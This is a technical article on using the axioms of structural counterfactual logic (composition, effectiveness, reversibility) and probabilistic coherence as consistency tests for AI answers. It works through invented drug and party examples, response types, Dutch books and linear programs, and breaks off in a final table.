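# Axioms of counterfactual logic as consistency tests for AI answers

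## Counterfactual questions and what a consistency test can show

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case had some fact been different. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on kinds of causal question, gives the example of civil courts, which ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Doctors ask counterfactual questions about treatments, and people now put them to AI systems. Nobody can check the answers against the facts, because the event in question never took place. But logic and probability theory still limit which answers can be true together. If a set of AI answers breaks those limits, a tester can tell that it contains an error without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

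Suppose a patient took a drug, their blood pressure fell, and they recovered. Let X stand for taking the drug, W for the fall in blood pressure and Y for recovery, each equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A doctor asks an AI whether the patient would have recovered without the drug.

### Why no outcome can settle the question

The patient's record shows what happened after the drug, but neither it nor any later event can show what would have happened without the drug. Nobody can observe both the treated and the untreated response of the same case, so nobody can observe what the treatment did to that case. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

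*Causal programming* (2018) argues in a footnote that withholding the drug next time would not show how the patient would have responded without it the first time, because the same patient at a later date is a different case. Holland accepts that two successive trials reveal both responses if the response does not depend on when it is measured and the earlier exposure has no lasting effect. Most people accept these assumptions for a light switch, but nobody can test them, and they seem implausible for a patient who has already recovered from the illness.

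A randomised trial avoids the problem by estimating the drug's average effect over many patients, which is useful but is not the effect on this patient. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, similarly point out that no conceivable experiment could sample how patients who died untreated would have fared with treatment. The gap also affects AI training. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models learn from data about what did happen, and so can approximate only the factual part of the possible outcomes.

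### A model of the case

No observation can make an answer right, so the standard account defines the right answer using a structural causal model, a set of equations that fix each variable's value from other variables and from background conditions. An invented model for the drug has four background conditions: S is 1 if the illness is severe, A is 1 if the doctor prescribes the drug even for mild illness, R is 1 if the patient's body responds to the drug, and C is 1 if a complication sets in.

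```
X := 1 if S = 1 or A = 1, otherwise 0
W := 1 if S = 0, or if X = 1 and R = 1, otherwise 0
Y := 1 if W = 1 and C = 0, otherwise 0
```

In words, every severe case gets the drug, and so do some mild ones. Blood pressure falls by itself in mild cases. In severe cases it falls only if the patient takes the drug and responds to it. A patient whose pressure has fallen recovers unless there is a complication.

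A unit, written u, is one case with all its background conditions fixed, here one set of values for S, A, R and C. Given u, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. Y_x(u) is the value Y would take in unit u if X were set to x. The doctor's question is about Y_0(u), recovery with the drug withheld.

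But the doctor does not know u. Suppose half of all cases are severe, a quarter of doctors would treat a mild case, three quarters of patients respond to the drug, one in ten has a complication, and these four conditions are independent. For 400 patients, the calculation takes three steps.

1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. Of the 200 mild cases, 50 get the drug and 45 of those recover. Of the 200 severe cases, all get the drug, 150 respond and 135 recover. So 180 patients share the history of this one: drug, fall in pressure, recovery.
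2. Intervene. Replace the first equation with X := 0, and keep S, A, R and C as they were for each of the 180.
3. Recompute. The 45 mild cases recover anyway. The 135 severe cases do not.

The chance that this patient would have recovered without the drug is therefore 45 in 180, or 25%. That figure reflects our uncertainty about which unit the patient is. For each unit the answer is yes or no, and it is no if the chart records a severe illness.

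### Three questions that sound alike

In English, we use nearly the same words for a forecast about people who skip the drug, a prediction about withholding it, and a question about one patient who took it, but the equations above give very different numbers for the three.

| Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of patients who take the drug recover? | P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 180 of 250, 72% |
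| What share of patients who do not take it recover? | P(Y=1 \| X=0) | 135 of 150, 90% |
| What share would recover if nobody received it? | P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 180 of 400, 45% |
| Would this patient, who took it and recovered, have recovered without it? | P(Y_0=1 \| X=1, W=1, Y=1) | 45 of 180, 25% |

The top two rows are conditional forecasts. The drug looks harmful in them only because the people who go without it are all mild cases. The third row, marked by "do", gives the effect of an intervention. If no one took the drug, 45% would recover, compared with about 79% if everyone took it, so the drug helps. Only the last row is counterfactual. It uses what happened to this patient, and a patient whom a doctor chose to treat is more likely to have been severely ill.

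The same gap appears in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, also about a drug. Of those who take it, 74% survive, yet only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it. Of the patients who died untreated, about 2% would have lived had they received it. The distinction also matters for AI models that generate driving video. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes forecasts, which predict a scene from its history and a new action, from counterfactual predictions, which also take into account how the recorded scene continued, with the other road users moving as they did.

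Many tests labelled "counterfactual" don't require the model to infer hidden facts from what happened. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that such tests often state every relevant fact, so the model only has to change one input and work forwards, which makes the question one about an intervention. To require this inference, they wrote short programs with a hidden variable, showed the output of one run, and asked what the output of that run would have been with a different input. Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini, were 25 to 40% less accurate on these questions than on the same programs with the hidden value revealed. A tester who wants counterfactual questions should therefore check that the answer depends on what actually happened.

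### Two readings of "if"

The phrase "if the patient had not taken the drug" is also ambiguous in a way that can reverse the answer. The calculation above took it to mean that an outside intervention removed the drug and left the patient as ill as before. Someone could instead reason that, because doctors treat every severe case, a patient who went without the drug would have been mildly ill, and a mild case with no complication recovers. On this second reading the answer is a certain yes, whereas the first gave 25%. If the patient's chart records a severe illness, the first reading gives a definite no and the second a definite yes.

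Philosophers call the second reading backtracking, because it reasons back from the changed fact to whatever must have caused it. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) describe the two readings as differing in what they hold fixed. The interventional reading keeps the background conditions and breaks an equation, while the backtracking reading keeps the equations and changes the background conditions as little as possible. Their example has three equations, X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values U_X, U_Y and U_Z are 1, 1 and −1. If Y had been 3, Z would be 3 under the interventional reading. Under backtracking, Z could be 3, 3.5 or 4, among other values, depending on whether the extra unit in Y came from U_Y, partly from U_Y and partly from X, or from X alone. Backtracking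 gives no single answer until someone specifies which background changes are more likely.

People use both readings. The psychological work that von Kügelgen and colleagues review suggests that people backtrack more when a question directs them to the causes of the changed fact, and mostly do not when it asks about effects. Wording and context matter too. An AI that changes readings between two questions can seem to contradict itself even when each answer is right on its own reading. For a tester, "Suppose the pharmacy had run out of the drug" is therefore safer than a bare "if".

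### Whether there is a true answer to miss

To call an answer wrong, a tester has to assume that a right one exists, and whether counterfactual questions have right answers is disputed. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes the dispute between Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models, and the statistician Philip Dawid. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a large randomised trial finds that half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, so that half the patients would recover whatever they took and the rest would never recover. Or half may recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. No trial of the drug on these patients could distinguish the two possibilities. Yet a patient who took the drug and recovered would certainly have recovered without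 it in the first case, and certainly would not have in the second.

Pearl thinks the question has a true answer that can't be learned from the data. Dawid objects that this assumes each patient has a fixed response to a treatment the patient never had. He argues that there is often no evidence for this kind of determinism, and concludes that the question has no meaning without it. Beckers accepts the objection to determinism but keeps the counterfactuals. In a model that lists all the real causes, the outcome under the treatment the patient didn't have keeps its ordinary probability, so the answer in this trial is one half.

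The dispute affects some tests more than others. Suppose an AI answers no to both "would the patient have recovered?" and "would the patient have failed to recover?" One answer must be wrong if every unit has a definite response, but both may be acceptable if chance played a part, since the patient might or might not have recovered. Answering yes to both questions is a contradiction on any view. A tester can avoid the dispute by asking for probabilities, or by asking about programs and puzzles whose equations involve no chance.

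### What a consistency test is

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the definition that suits this purpose. They had in mind AI systems whose answers humans cannot check, and they assume that the true answers are unknown but exist. A consistency test needs a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds among the questions, Q must hold among their true answers. A model f, which gives the answer f(x) to the question x, is consistent with respect to the pair if

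P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for all questions. Their example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Whatever the merits of that figure, the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Software engineers use the same method under the name of metamorphic testing, where they check a relation between several runs of a program.

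In the drug example, the two questions are whether the patient would have recovered within a week without the drug, and whether the patient would have recovered within a month without it. P holds because the questions concern the same patient and the same change, read in the same way, and differ only in that the second deadline is later. Q is the rule that a yes to the first question requires a yes to the second. This rule holds under any equations, and it has to, because nobody has the equations for a real patient. The logic of counterfactuals supplies less obvious rules that are equally general, including composition, effectiveness and reversibility, three axioms that Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* states for structural causal models.

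Suppose the AI answers yes for the week and no for the month. Two true answers would satisfy the rule, and these don't, so at least one is wrong. The proof uses no medical knowledge or information about the patient.

The inconsistency also does not show which answer is wrong. If the patient would have recovered within the week, the AI is wrong about the month. If the patient would still have been ill after a month, the AI is wrong about the week. If the patient would have recovered in the third week, both answers are wrong. The two answers give no reason to favour any of these possibilities, so anyone who wants to correct the AI needs further evidence.

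A violation proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions. Fluri and colleagues therefore mainly use such rules, and accept that they will find fewer errors as a result. A tester could add rules that usually hold, for instance that a longer course of the drug would not have slowed recovery, but a person would then have to examine each violation before calling it a mistake.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. An AI that answers yes to both questions satisfies the rule, but both answers are wrong if the patient would have died without the drug. An AI that said yes to every question about recovery, for every patient and deadline, would never break this rule.

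## The three axioms and the answers they forbid

The rule about deadlines compares two outcomes under one supposition. The axioms of counterfactual logic compare suppositions: what follows from supposing one thing, then another, then both together. David Galles and Judea Pearl named three of these axioms in 1998. Halpern states them in roughly this form, where Y_xw(u) is the value Y would take in unit u if we set X to x and W to w:

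```
Composition:    if W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_xw(u) = y
Effectiveness:  X_xw(u) = x
Reversibility:  if Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y
```

In composition and reversibility, X can stand for one variable, several or none. If it stands for none, Y_x(u) is Y(u), the value Y actually had. All three axioms hold for any equations without feedback, meaning that no variable influences itself through a loop of others.

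### Composition

Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Suppose an AI gives these answers about the patient who took the drug, had a fall in blood pressure and recovered:

- Without the drug, the patient's blood pressure would still have fallen.
- Without the drug, the patient would not have recovered.
- If the patient had gone without the drug and something else had brought their blood pressure down, they would have recovered.

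A doctor could believe any one of these, because pressure falls by itself in mild cases, some patients need the drug, and a fall in pressure helps. But if the pressure would have fallen anyway, bringing it down changes nothing, and the AI has given opposite outcomes for the same situation. In symbols, W_0(u) = 1 and Y_0(u) = 0, so composition requires that the patient stay ill when we set X to 0 and W to 1.

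The "something else" has to affect only blood pressure. If the AI imagined a second drug that also treated the illness directly, all three answers could be true, and the flaw would be in the question.

Galles and Pearl wrote composition as an equation: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u). The equation also lets us infer Y_x(u) from Y_xw(u). It follows from the version above if Y_x(u) has exactly one value, because that version then gives Y_xw(u) the same value.

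A special case of composition ties counterfactuals to facts. When no variable has been set and the drug X takes the place of W, composition implies that if X(u) = x and Y(u) = y, then Y_x(u) = y. For example, a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered had they taken the drug.

An AI can get even this obvious case wrong by answering about patients in general. In the drug model, about 79% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, but for this patient the answer is yes. The special case also lets the tester identify which answer is wrong, which most consistency tests don't. The patient's chart records the recovery, so an AI answer that disagrees with the chart is wrong.

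### Effectiveness

A variable that we set to a value has that value. An AI can violate this axiom by contradicting a supposition while working out its consequences. Suppose it says that if the patient's blood pressure had stayed high all week, the doctor would have given a second dose of the drug on Wednesday, which would have brought the pressure down by Friday. Each step is plausible, because doctors do respond to high blood pressure with more of the drug, and the drug does lower it. But together the steps imply that the pressure both stayed high all week and came down by Friday.

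The second answer breaks the axiom on its own, because the question set W to 0 and the answer makes it 1. The first answer only makes the mistake easy to miss. If the AI goes on to say that the patient would have recovered because their pressure came down, it has answered a question about a different supposition.

### Reversibility

Reversibility is the least obvious of the three. If setting W to w gives Y the value y, and setting Y to y gives W the value w, then Y is y without either setting. Consider four answers about a party:

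- Had Ann come, Bob would have come.
- Had Bob come, Ann would have come.
- Had Ann stayed away, Bob would have stayed away.
- Had Bob stayed away, Ann would have stayed away.

Let A be 1 if Ann comes and B be 1 if Bob comes. According to the two answers about coming, setting A to 1 makes B 1, and setting B to 1 makes A 1. By reversibility, B was in fact 1, so Bob was at the party. According to the two answers about staying away, setting A to 0 makes B 0, and setting B to 0 makes A 0. By reversibility, B was in fact 0, so Bob was not at the party. At least one of the four answers is therefore false.

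Yet if Ann and Bob are a couple, all four sound right. We think that if Ann had come, the two of them must have decided to go, so Bob would have come too. This reasoning is called backtracking because it changes the earlier decision behind both their choices, whereas the interventional reading keeps that decision fixed. If they had decided to go and both went, Bob would still have gone even if a late phone call had kept Ann at home, so both answers about staying away are false. If they had decided to stay in, both answers about coming are false.

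Other arrangements make a different answer false. If Bob goes wherever Ann goes, and both went, the only false answer is that Ann would have stayed away if Bob had. On the interventional reading, no arrangement without feedback makes all four answers true. People can accept all four only by reasoning back to a common cause, so a tester who uses reversibility has to word the questions to prevent this reasoning.

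In a model without feedback, reversibility follows from composition. Suppose that setting A to a makes B equal b, and setting B to b makes A equal a. Because the model has no feedback, at least one of the two variables does not influence the other.

1. If A has no influence on B, then B has the same value whether or not we set A. Setting A to a makes B equal b, so B was b already.
2. If B has no influence on A, then A was a already, by the same reasoning. Composition says that setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, so B was already b as well.

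The argument is the same if we hold other variables fixed throughout. Halpern also proves reversibility for models with feedback, if the equations have exactly one solution after any setting. The outcome of setting W to w and the outcome of setting Y to y both solve the equations that remain when we set W and Y together. Those equations have only one solution, so the two outcomes are the same. That outcome satisfies W's own equation because it arises when we set only Y, and Y's own equation because it arises when we set only W. It therefore solves the original equations, and in it Y is y.

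Early statements of this axiom have a gap that matters when tests are generated automatically. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, points out that W and Y must be different variables, a condition missing from the 1998 and 2000 versions. Without it, we could conclude from the fact that setting Y to y makes Y equal y that Y already equaled y without being set.

### Changing a fact and changing it back

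Image-editing researchers use "reversibility" for a different condition from the axiom. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, turned the three axioms into measurements for systems that alter one attribute of a picture, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. For composition, they ask for the attributes the picture already has and measure how much the picture changes. For effectiveness, they alter an attribute and have a classifier read it off the result. For what they call reversibility, they run a round-trip test, in which they alter an attribute, alter it back, and measure the distance from the original picture.

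The patient shows why. They took the drug and recovered.

1. Set X to 0. This replaces the equation for X with X := 0.
2. Now set X to 1. This replaces X := 0 with X := 1, and nothing of the first change remains. The later setting overrides the earlier one, so the model is the one we would have had by setting X to 1 directly, and the outcome is Y_1(u).
3. The patient took the drug in fact, so X was 1 anyway. By composition, Y_1(u) equals Y(u), and the patient recovers.

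This argument uses only composition and the overriding rule. The axiom of reversibility concerns two variables, each set in a separate supposition, while the round trip sets one variable twice, so an AI can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose Ann and Bob both came to the party, and an AI gives the four answers above. If Ann is kept away, Bob stays away, and if she is then brought back, Bob comes, as he did originally. A round trip that starts with Bob also restores the original outcome. The four answers therefore pass every round-trip test, even though they contradict one another.

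Monteiro and colleagues derive the round trip from a different assumption, that the picture and its attributes fully determine the background conditions. They need this because their systems see only the altered picture when reversing the change. The patient example can lose information in a similar way. In the drug model, 220 of the 400 patients would not recover if nobody received the drug, and 135 of those 220 would recover with it. Suppose an AI first concludes that our patient would not have recovered without the drug. If it then knows only that this person stays ill when a doctor withholds the drug, it can only say that restoring the drug gives a 61% chance of recovery. The right answer is yes, because the patient did recover. A failed round trip may therefore mean that the second question left out too much of the original case.

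A round-trip question also puts one counterfactual inside another, which Halpern's language of 2000 does not allow. Barbero notes in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* that in deterministic models without feedback, every such nested question is equivalent to an unnested one. The overriding rule in step 2 shows one way to remove the nesting.

### What the axioms can prove

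A set of axioms is sound for a class of models if everything we can prove from it is true in every model of the class. Sound axioms give a tester no false alarms, because true answers never violate them. The set is complete if everything true in every model of the class is provable from it. With complete axioms, a tester can prove that a set of answers is contradictory whenever no model in the class makes them all true.

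Galles and Pearl proved both results in 1998 for models whose causal order someone has fixed in advance. Halpern extended them in 2000 to models without feedback in general, and then to models with it. Composition, effectiveness and reversibility are not enough by themselves. The proofs also need ordinary logic and some further axioms:

- *Definiteness*: Y_x(u) has at least one of the values that Y can take.
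- *Uniqueness*, which Halpern renames equality: Y_x(u) has at most one value.
- *Recursiveness*: influence never runs in a circle. If X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to X_k, then X_k does not affect X₀.

Here, one variable affects another if changing the first would change the second for some unit and some setting of the remaining variables. The axioms a tester may use depend on the class of models.

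| Class of models | Complete set of axioms, besides ordinary logic |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Definiteness, uniqueness, composition, effectiveness, recursiveness |
| Feedback, but exactly one solution after any setting | Definiteness, uniqueness, composition, effectiveness, reversibility |
| Any equations, including those with several solutions or none | Weaker versions, which distinguish what holds in some solution from what holds in all |

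Recursiveness rules out some sets of answers that the other axioms allow. We can retell an example from Halpern's 2018 paper with a third guest, Carol. Had Ann come, Bob would have come and Carol would not. Had Bob come, Carol would have come and Ann would not. Had Carol come, Ann would have come and Bob would not. Halpern constructs equations with feedback that make all three statements true and have exactly one solution after any setting. Equations without feedback cannot make them all true, because one guest would have to be first in the causal order, unaffected by the other two. Ann cannot be first, because she stays away if we bring Bob and comes if we bring Carol, and the same reasoning rules out Bob and Carol. A tester who checks the guests only in pairs could miss this, and Halpern shows that loops of every length need checking.

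The completeness proof explains why the axioms can test whether some set of structural equations would produce a given set of answers, but nothing further. The proof starts with any set of answers that does not contradict the axioms and extends it, without creating a contradiction, to answer every other question about the same variables. Some of those questions set every variable except one. Their answers give the remaining variable's value for each combination of the others, which is what a structural equation does. Together, these answers provide a full set of equations, and the axioms guarantee that the equations reproduce all the other answers.

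So the tester doesn't need to look for further general rules, because any contradiction that follows from the logic of cause and effect alone follows from the axioms in the table. If the equations always have exactly one solution, the tester can also ignore variables that the questions never mention. Halpern proves that a set of answers about three variables is possible in a model with a hundred variables if and only if it is possible in a model with just those three. A computer can check the answers, but the problem becomes NP-complete as the number of variables grows, so it is probably intractable in the worst case. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) extends completeness to models with infinitely many variables, which it uses for questions such as what a radar would have shown had there been five more aircraft.

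The same theorem also limits what the tests can detect. Every set of answers that passes is true in some model, so no further test based on logic alone can rule it out. For example, an AI could say of every supposition that nothing else would have been different. It would say that without the drug, the pressure would still have fallen and the patient would still have recovered, and that the patient would also have recovered if the pressure had stayed high. All of these answers are true in a model where every equation is a constant. They satisfy every axiom in the first two rows of the table, so the AI would pass even if the drug had saved the patient's life.

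To catch such an AI, a tester has to add knowledge about the case. Timing is often the easiest kind to add. The completeness result of Galles and Pearl uses an extra axiom, under which setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. Suppose a patient's blood pressure fell in the first week and the patient recovered in the fourth. An AI that says the pressure would not have fallen if the patient had not recovered breaks this axiom, although its answer may break none of the general ones. The AI that finds no effects anywhere would also pass this test. To catch it, the tester needs a fact about the drug itself, for instance that no severe case recovers without treatment.

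### Where the axioms fail

Of the three axioms, only effectiveness holds in all the rival theories discussed below. An answer that violates composition or reversibility may therefore come from a different theory of counterfactuals and isn't necessarily a mistake.

Reversibility fails when two things depend on each other and the equations have more than one solution. Suppose Ann will come to the party if and only if Bob does, and Bob will come if and only if Ann does. The equations are A := B and B := A. All four answers about the party are then true without backtracking. The equations allow both guests to come or both to stay away, so they do not determine whether Bob was there, and definiteness fails. The weaker reversibility that Halpern proves for such models implies only that each outcome is possible, which is not a contradiction.

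Halpern mentions supply and demand, and populations of rabbits and wolves, as real cases of mutual dependence. A tester can usually avoid the problem by assigning a time to each variable, as Halpern also suggests. If Ann's decision at six depends on what Bob said at five, and Bob's decision at six depends on what Ann said at five, there is no loop and reversibility applies again. The feedback models in the middle row of the table seem to matter less in practice, since in 2018 Halpern knew of no interesting real situation that required one.

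Including dates in a question also helps prevent apparent violations of composition. Ibeling and Icard study models that are computer programs, and note that holding a variable at its actual value can change what the rest of the program does. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0, uses it in a calculation, and later changes it to 1. The final value is 1, but if we hold the variable at 1 from the start, the calculation comes out differently. The patient's blood pressure also changed over time, from high on Monday to lower by Friday. If an AI takes "had the pressure been at the lower level" to mean the whole week, it can give a correct answer that seems to break composition. Adding "on Friday" removes the ambiguity.

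Chance raises a deeper problem for composition. Someone tosses a coin and it lands heads. Had they tossed it, would it have landed heads? By the special case of composition, it would have, because they did toss it and it did land heads. In Barbero's models, where a cause can leave several outcomes open, it might have landed tails. Barbero reasons that an intervention replaces the actual toss with one forced from outside, which could land either way.

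Only a weaker form of composition holds in these models. If setting X to x might lead to both W being w and Y being y, then setting X to x and W to w might lead to Y being y. Counterfactuals are no longer tied to observed facts, so an AI that says of the recovered patient "with the drug, they might have recovered" has made no error, even though the patient took the drug and recovered.

The definition of a unit implies the opposite, because u fixes every background condition, including how each chance event turns out. Pearl and Dawid disagree about whether a real patient has such a u. A tester who wants to rely on composition can include the assumption in the question by asking what would have happened if every chance event had turned out as it actually did.

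Reversibility can fail for "might" answers even when no chance is involved. In another of Barbero's examples, we know that someone has pressed exactly one of two switches, but not which one. If we pressed the left switch, both might end up pressed, since the right one may have been pressed already. The same is true if we pressed the right switch. Reversibility for "might" would then imply that both switches might be pressed now, which we know is false. The axiom holds for a single, fully described case, but here we don't know which of two cases we are in. An AI that answers "might" because it lacks information can likewise violate the axiom without making a mistake.

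The best-known rival to structural causal models is philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory. On Lewis's account, "if Ann had come, Bob would have come" is true if Bob comes in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where Ann comes. Halpern shows that composition and effectiveness hold on this account and that reversibility can fail. Halpern's counterexample has three variables, but the party is a simpler one. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob came, and that a world where both come is more like ours than a world where only one does, perhaps because they do everything together. Then all four answers are true on Lewis's account: if either had come, the other would have too, and if either had stayed away, as both did, the other would have stayed away as well.

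This defence of the four answers is weaker than it looks. Lewis's logic leaves open how to compare worlds, but Lewis himself preferred comparisons that avoid backtracking. Barbero and Sandu (2018), in *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence*, remark that Lewis's "local miracle", a small breach of the laws of nature that makes the supposition true, acts as an intervention. A local miracle that brought Ann to the party would leave Bob at home, so the first answer would be false.

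The disagreement disappears when the variables have a clear causal order. Halpern adds a no-feedback condition to Lewis's theory. The variables must have an order in which setting a later one never changes an earlier one. For questions that set variables to particular values, exactly the same statements are then valid in Lewis's theory and in structural causal models without feedback. So a follower of Lewis who accepts that the drug affects blood pressure and blood pressure affects recovery, with no effects in the other direction, must count the same sets of answers as contradictory.

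The match between Lewis's theory and structural causal models does not extend to suppositions that contain "or". Lewis's theory gives a meaning to "had Ann or Bob come", but a structural causal model has no obvious way to set one variable or another. The axioms do not cover such questions, so a tester who wants to use them has to ask about each guest separately.

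## When probabilities given to counterfactuals fit together

AI models usually answer with probabilities, and the axioms restrict those too. If n statements about a case cannot all be true, at least one is false in every unit, so their probabilities can add up to at most n − 1. On the interventional reading, the four answers about Ann and Bob's party cannot all be true, so their probabilities can total at most 3. An AI that gives each answer 0.8 has made an error, but one that hedges more and gives each 0.75 has not broken this rule.

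Composition gives a rule relating two probabilities. Suppose that without the drug, a patient's blood pressure would have fallen and they would have recovered. Then they would also have recovered if we had withheld the drug and lowered their blood pressure ourselves. The second event happens for every patient for whom the first does, so it must be at least as probable. An AI that gives 0.45 to the first and 0.40 to the second is wrong about at least one of them.

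### Four ways to respond to a drug

With one yes/no cause and one yes/no outcome, we can cover every such rule at once by listing the ways a patient could respond, called response types. The last column shows how many of the drug model's 400 patients are of each type.

| Response type | With the drug | Without the drug | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | 180 |
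| Helped | Recovers | Stays ill | 135 |
| Harmed | Stays ill | Recovers | 0 |
| Never recovers | Stays ill | Stays ill | 85 |

Every unit has exactly one type, so the four shares add up to 1 and none is negative. Every probability about the drug's effect on recovery is a sum of some of these shares:

```
P(recovers if treated)   = always + helped
P(recovers if untreated) = always + harmed
```

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the drug's average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed.

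Suppose an AI says that a patient would recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.5 if untreated, and that the drug helps them, meaning they would recover only if treated, with probability 0.15. A patient who would recover if treated either is helped by the drug or would recover anyway, so the probability of recovering either way must be 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. The probability that the drug harms them, meaning they would recover only if untreated, must then be 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, which is impossible.

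The first two answers imply that at most 0.5 of patients would recover both with and without the drug, because all of these patients recover untreated. The share is at least 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, because the group that recovers with treatment and the group that recovers without it must overlap by at least that much. The share helped by the drug is 0.7 minus this overlap, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.5. It is 0.2 if the drug harms nobody, and 0.5 if every patient would recover under at least one of the two conditions. Even a perfect trial would establish only the 0.7 and the 0.5, so any answer in the range would be consistent with its results.

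The same range limits the answer to the doctor's original question. If a trial assigned the drug at random, the patients who took it and recovered make up 0.7 of the treated group, and between 0.2 and 0.5 of that group would have recovered anyway. So the probability that a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it is between 29% and 71%. *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) asked a language model for counterfactual probabilities that the data left open. On 28% of the causal models tested, the language model's answer fell outside the possible range, meaning that no causal model could produce it.

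Records of what patients chose can narrow the range. Composition connects these records to the response types, because a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered if treated. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) uses a trial in which 49% recover if treated and 21% if untreated, so the drug would help between 28% and 49% of patients. It adds invented records from the same population, in which 28% chose the drug and recovered, and 16% declined it and stayed ill. Anyone the drug would help belongs to one of these two groups, so it would help at most 44%. An AI that answered 47% would pass a test based on the trial alone but fail one that also used the records.

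### De Finetti's theorem and the largest guaranteed profit

With more than a few answers, a negative share is hard to spot by hand. The general method treats each probability the AI stated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The AI has to buy or sell tickets at those prices. A bettor who can choose tickets that guarantee a profit whatever happens has a Dutch book against the AI.

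The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities for a finite set of events allow no Dutch book if and only if they are coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution could produce them. Andrews (2026) infers in *Revealed Rationality* that if an AI's answers allow no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

In the drug example, the bettor receives 0.70 for a ticket on recovery if treated. They pay 0.50 for a ticket on recovery if untreated and 0.15 for one on being helped. That leaves them with 0.05.

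| Response type | Bettor pays out | Bettor collects | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Helped | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

A bettor could make any profit they liked by buying more tickets, so a useful score has to limit the total stake. With one third of a ticket on each event, the guaranteed profit is 0.05/3, or about 0.017 per unit staked. To find the best bets for any set of answers, a computer can solve a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to conditions that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns:

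```
Choose stakes b1, ..., bn and a profit t to make t as large as possible, where

  b1(M1j − p1) + ... + bn(Mnj − pn) ≥ t   for every response type j
  |b1| + ... + |bn| ≤ 1
```

Here p1 is the AI's probability for the first event, and M1j is 1 if that event happens for response type j and 0 if it does not. A positive stake buys a bet and a negative stake sells one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this program to score forecasts of stock returns, and its worked example also assigns probability one third to each of three events.

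Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds the coherent probabilities closest to the AI's answers, where distance is the largest change to any single answer. In the drug example, it lowers 0.7 to 0.683 and raises 0.5 to 0.517 and 0.15 to 0.167, so that the last two add up to the first. Each answer moves by 0.05/3, and the largest change can't be smaller than this because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.05.

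Andrews and Sarkar prove the general result by imagining an opponent who chooses the shares of the response types. If the bettor knew those shares, they would put their whole stake on the answer furthest from its correct value and expect to earn the difference between the two. The opponent would therefore choose the shares that make the largest such difference as small as possible, and that minimum is the distance in the dual. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can guarantee the same amount even if they have to choose first.

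This score divides the error evenly among the three answers. If a trial had established the 0.7 and the 0.5, only the 0.15 could change, and it would have to rise by at least 0.05, which is three times the score. Other scores, described in the next section, divide the error differently. The score also depends on which questions the tester asks. Without the question about being helped, the other two answers are coherent and the score is zero. Adding questions can raise the score but never lower it.

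### Bets that nobody can settle

Nobody could settle all three of these bets, because we never see how the same patient does both with the drug and without it. Andrews and Sarkar also scored forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead, but we will eventually see those returns. No bettor can collect on a counterfactual, so the threat of losing money is a poor reason for an AI to be coherent.

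We can use the distance without the bets. Andrews and Sarkar treat their "profits" as a measure of incoherence, not as money anyone could make. On this reading, 0.017 is the distance between the answers and the nearest ones that a mix of response types could produce. That gives the number a meaning, but it doesn't explain why coherence matters.

Inconsistent answers matter partly because people act on them, and a decision can depend on which answers they use. Watson and Beckers discuss a proposed rule under which a doctor gives a treatment only if the chance of helping is more than three times the chance of harming. Suppose the AI, asked separately, puts the chance of harm at 0.08. Its answer for the chance of helping, 0.15, is less than three times that (0.24), so under the rule the doctor should withhold the drug. But the average effect is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so a 0.08 chance of harm implies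 a 0.28 chance of helping, which is more than 0.24, and the doctor should give it.

The accuracy argument is more general. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, which implies that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whatever the truth is. "Nearest" means closest in straight-line distance, but in the drug example this gives the same adjusted answers as the dual.

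| If the patient's type is | Brier score of 0.7, 0.5, 0.15 | Brier score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
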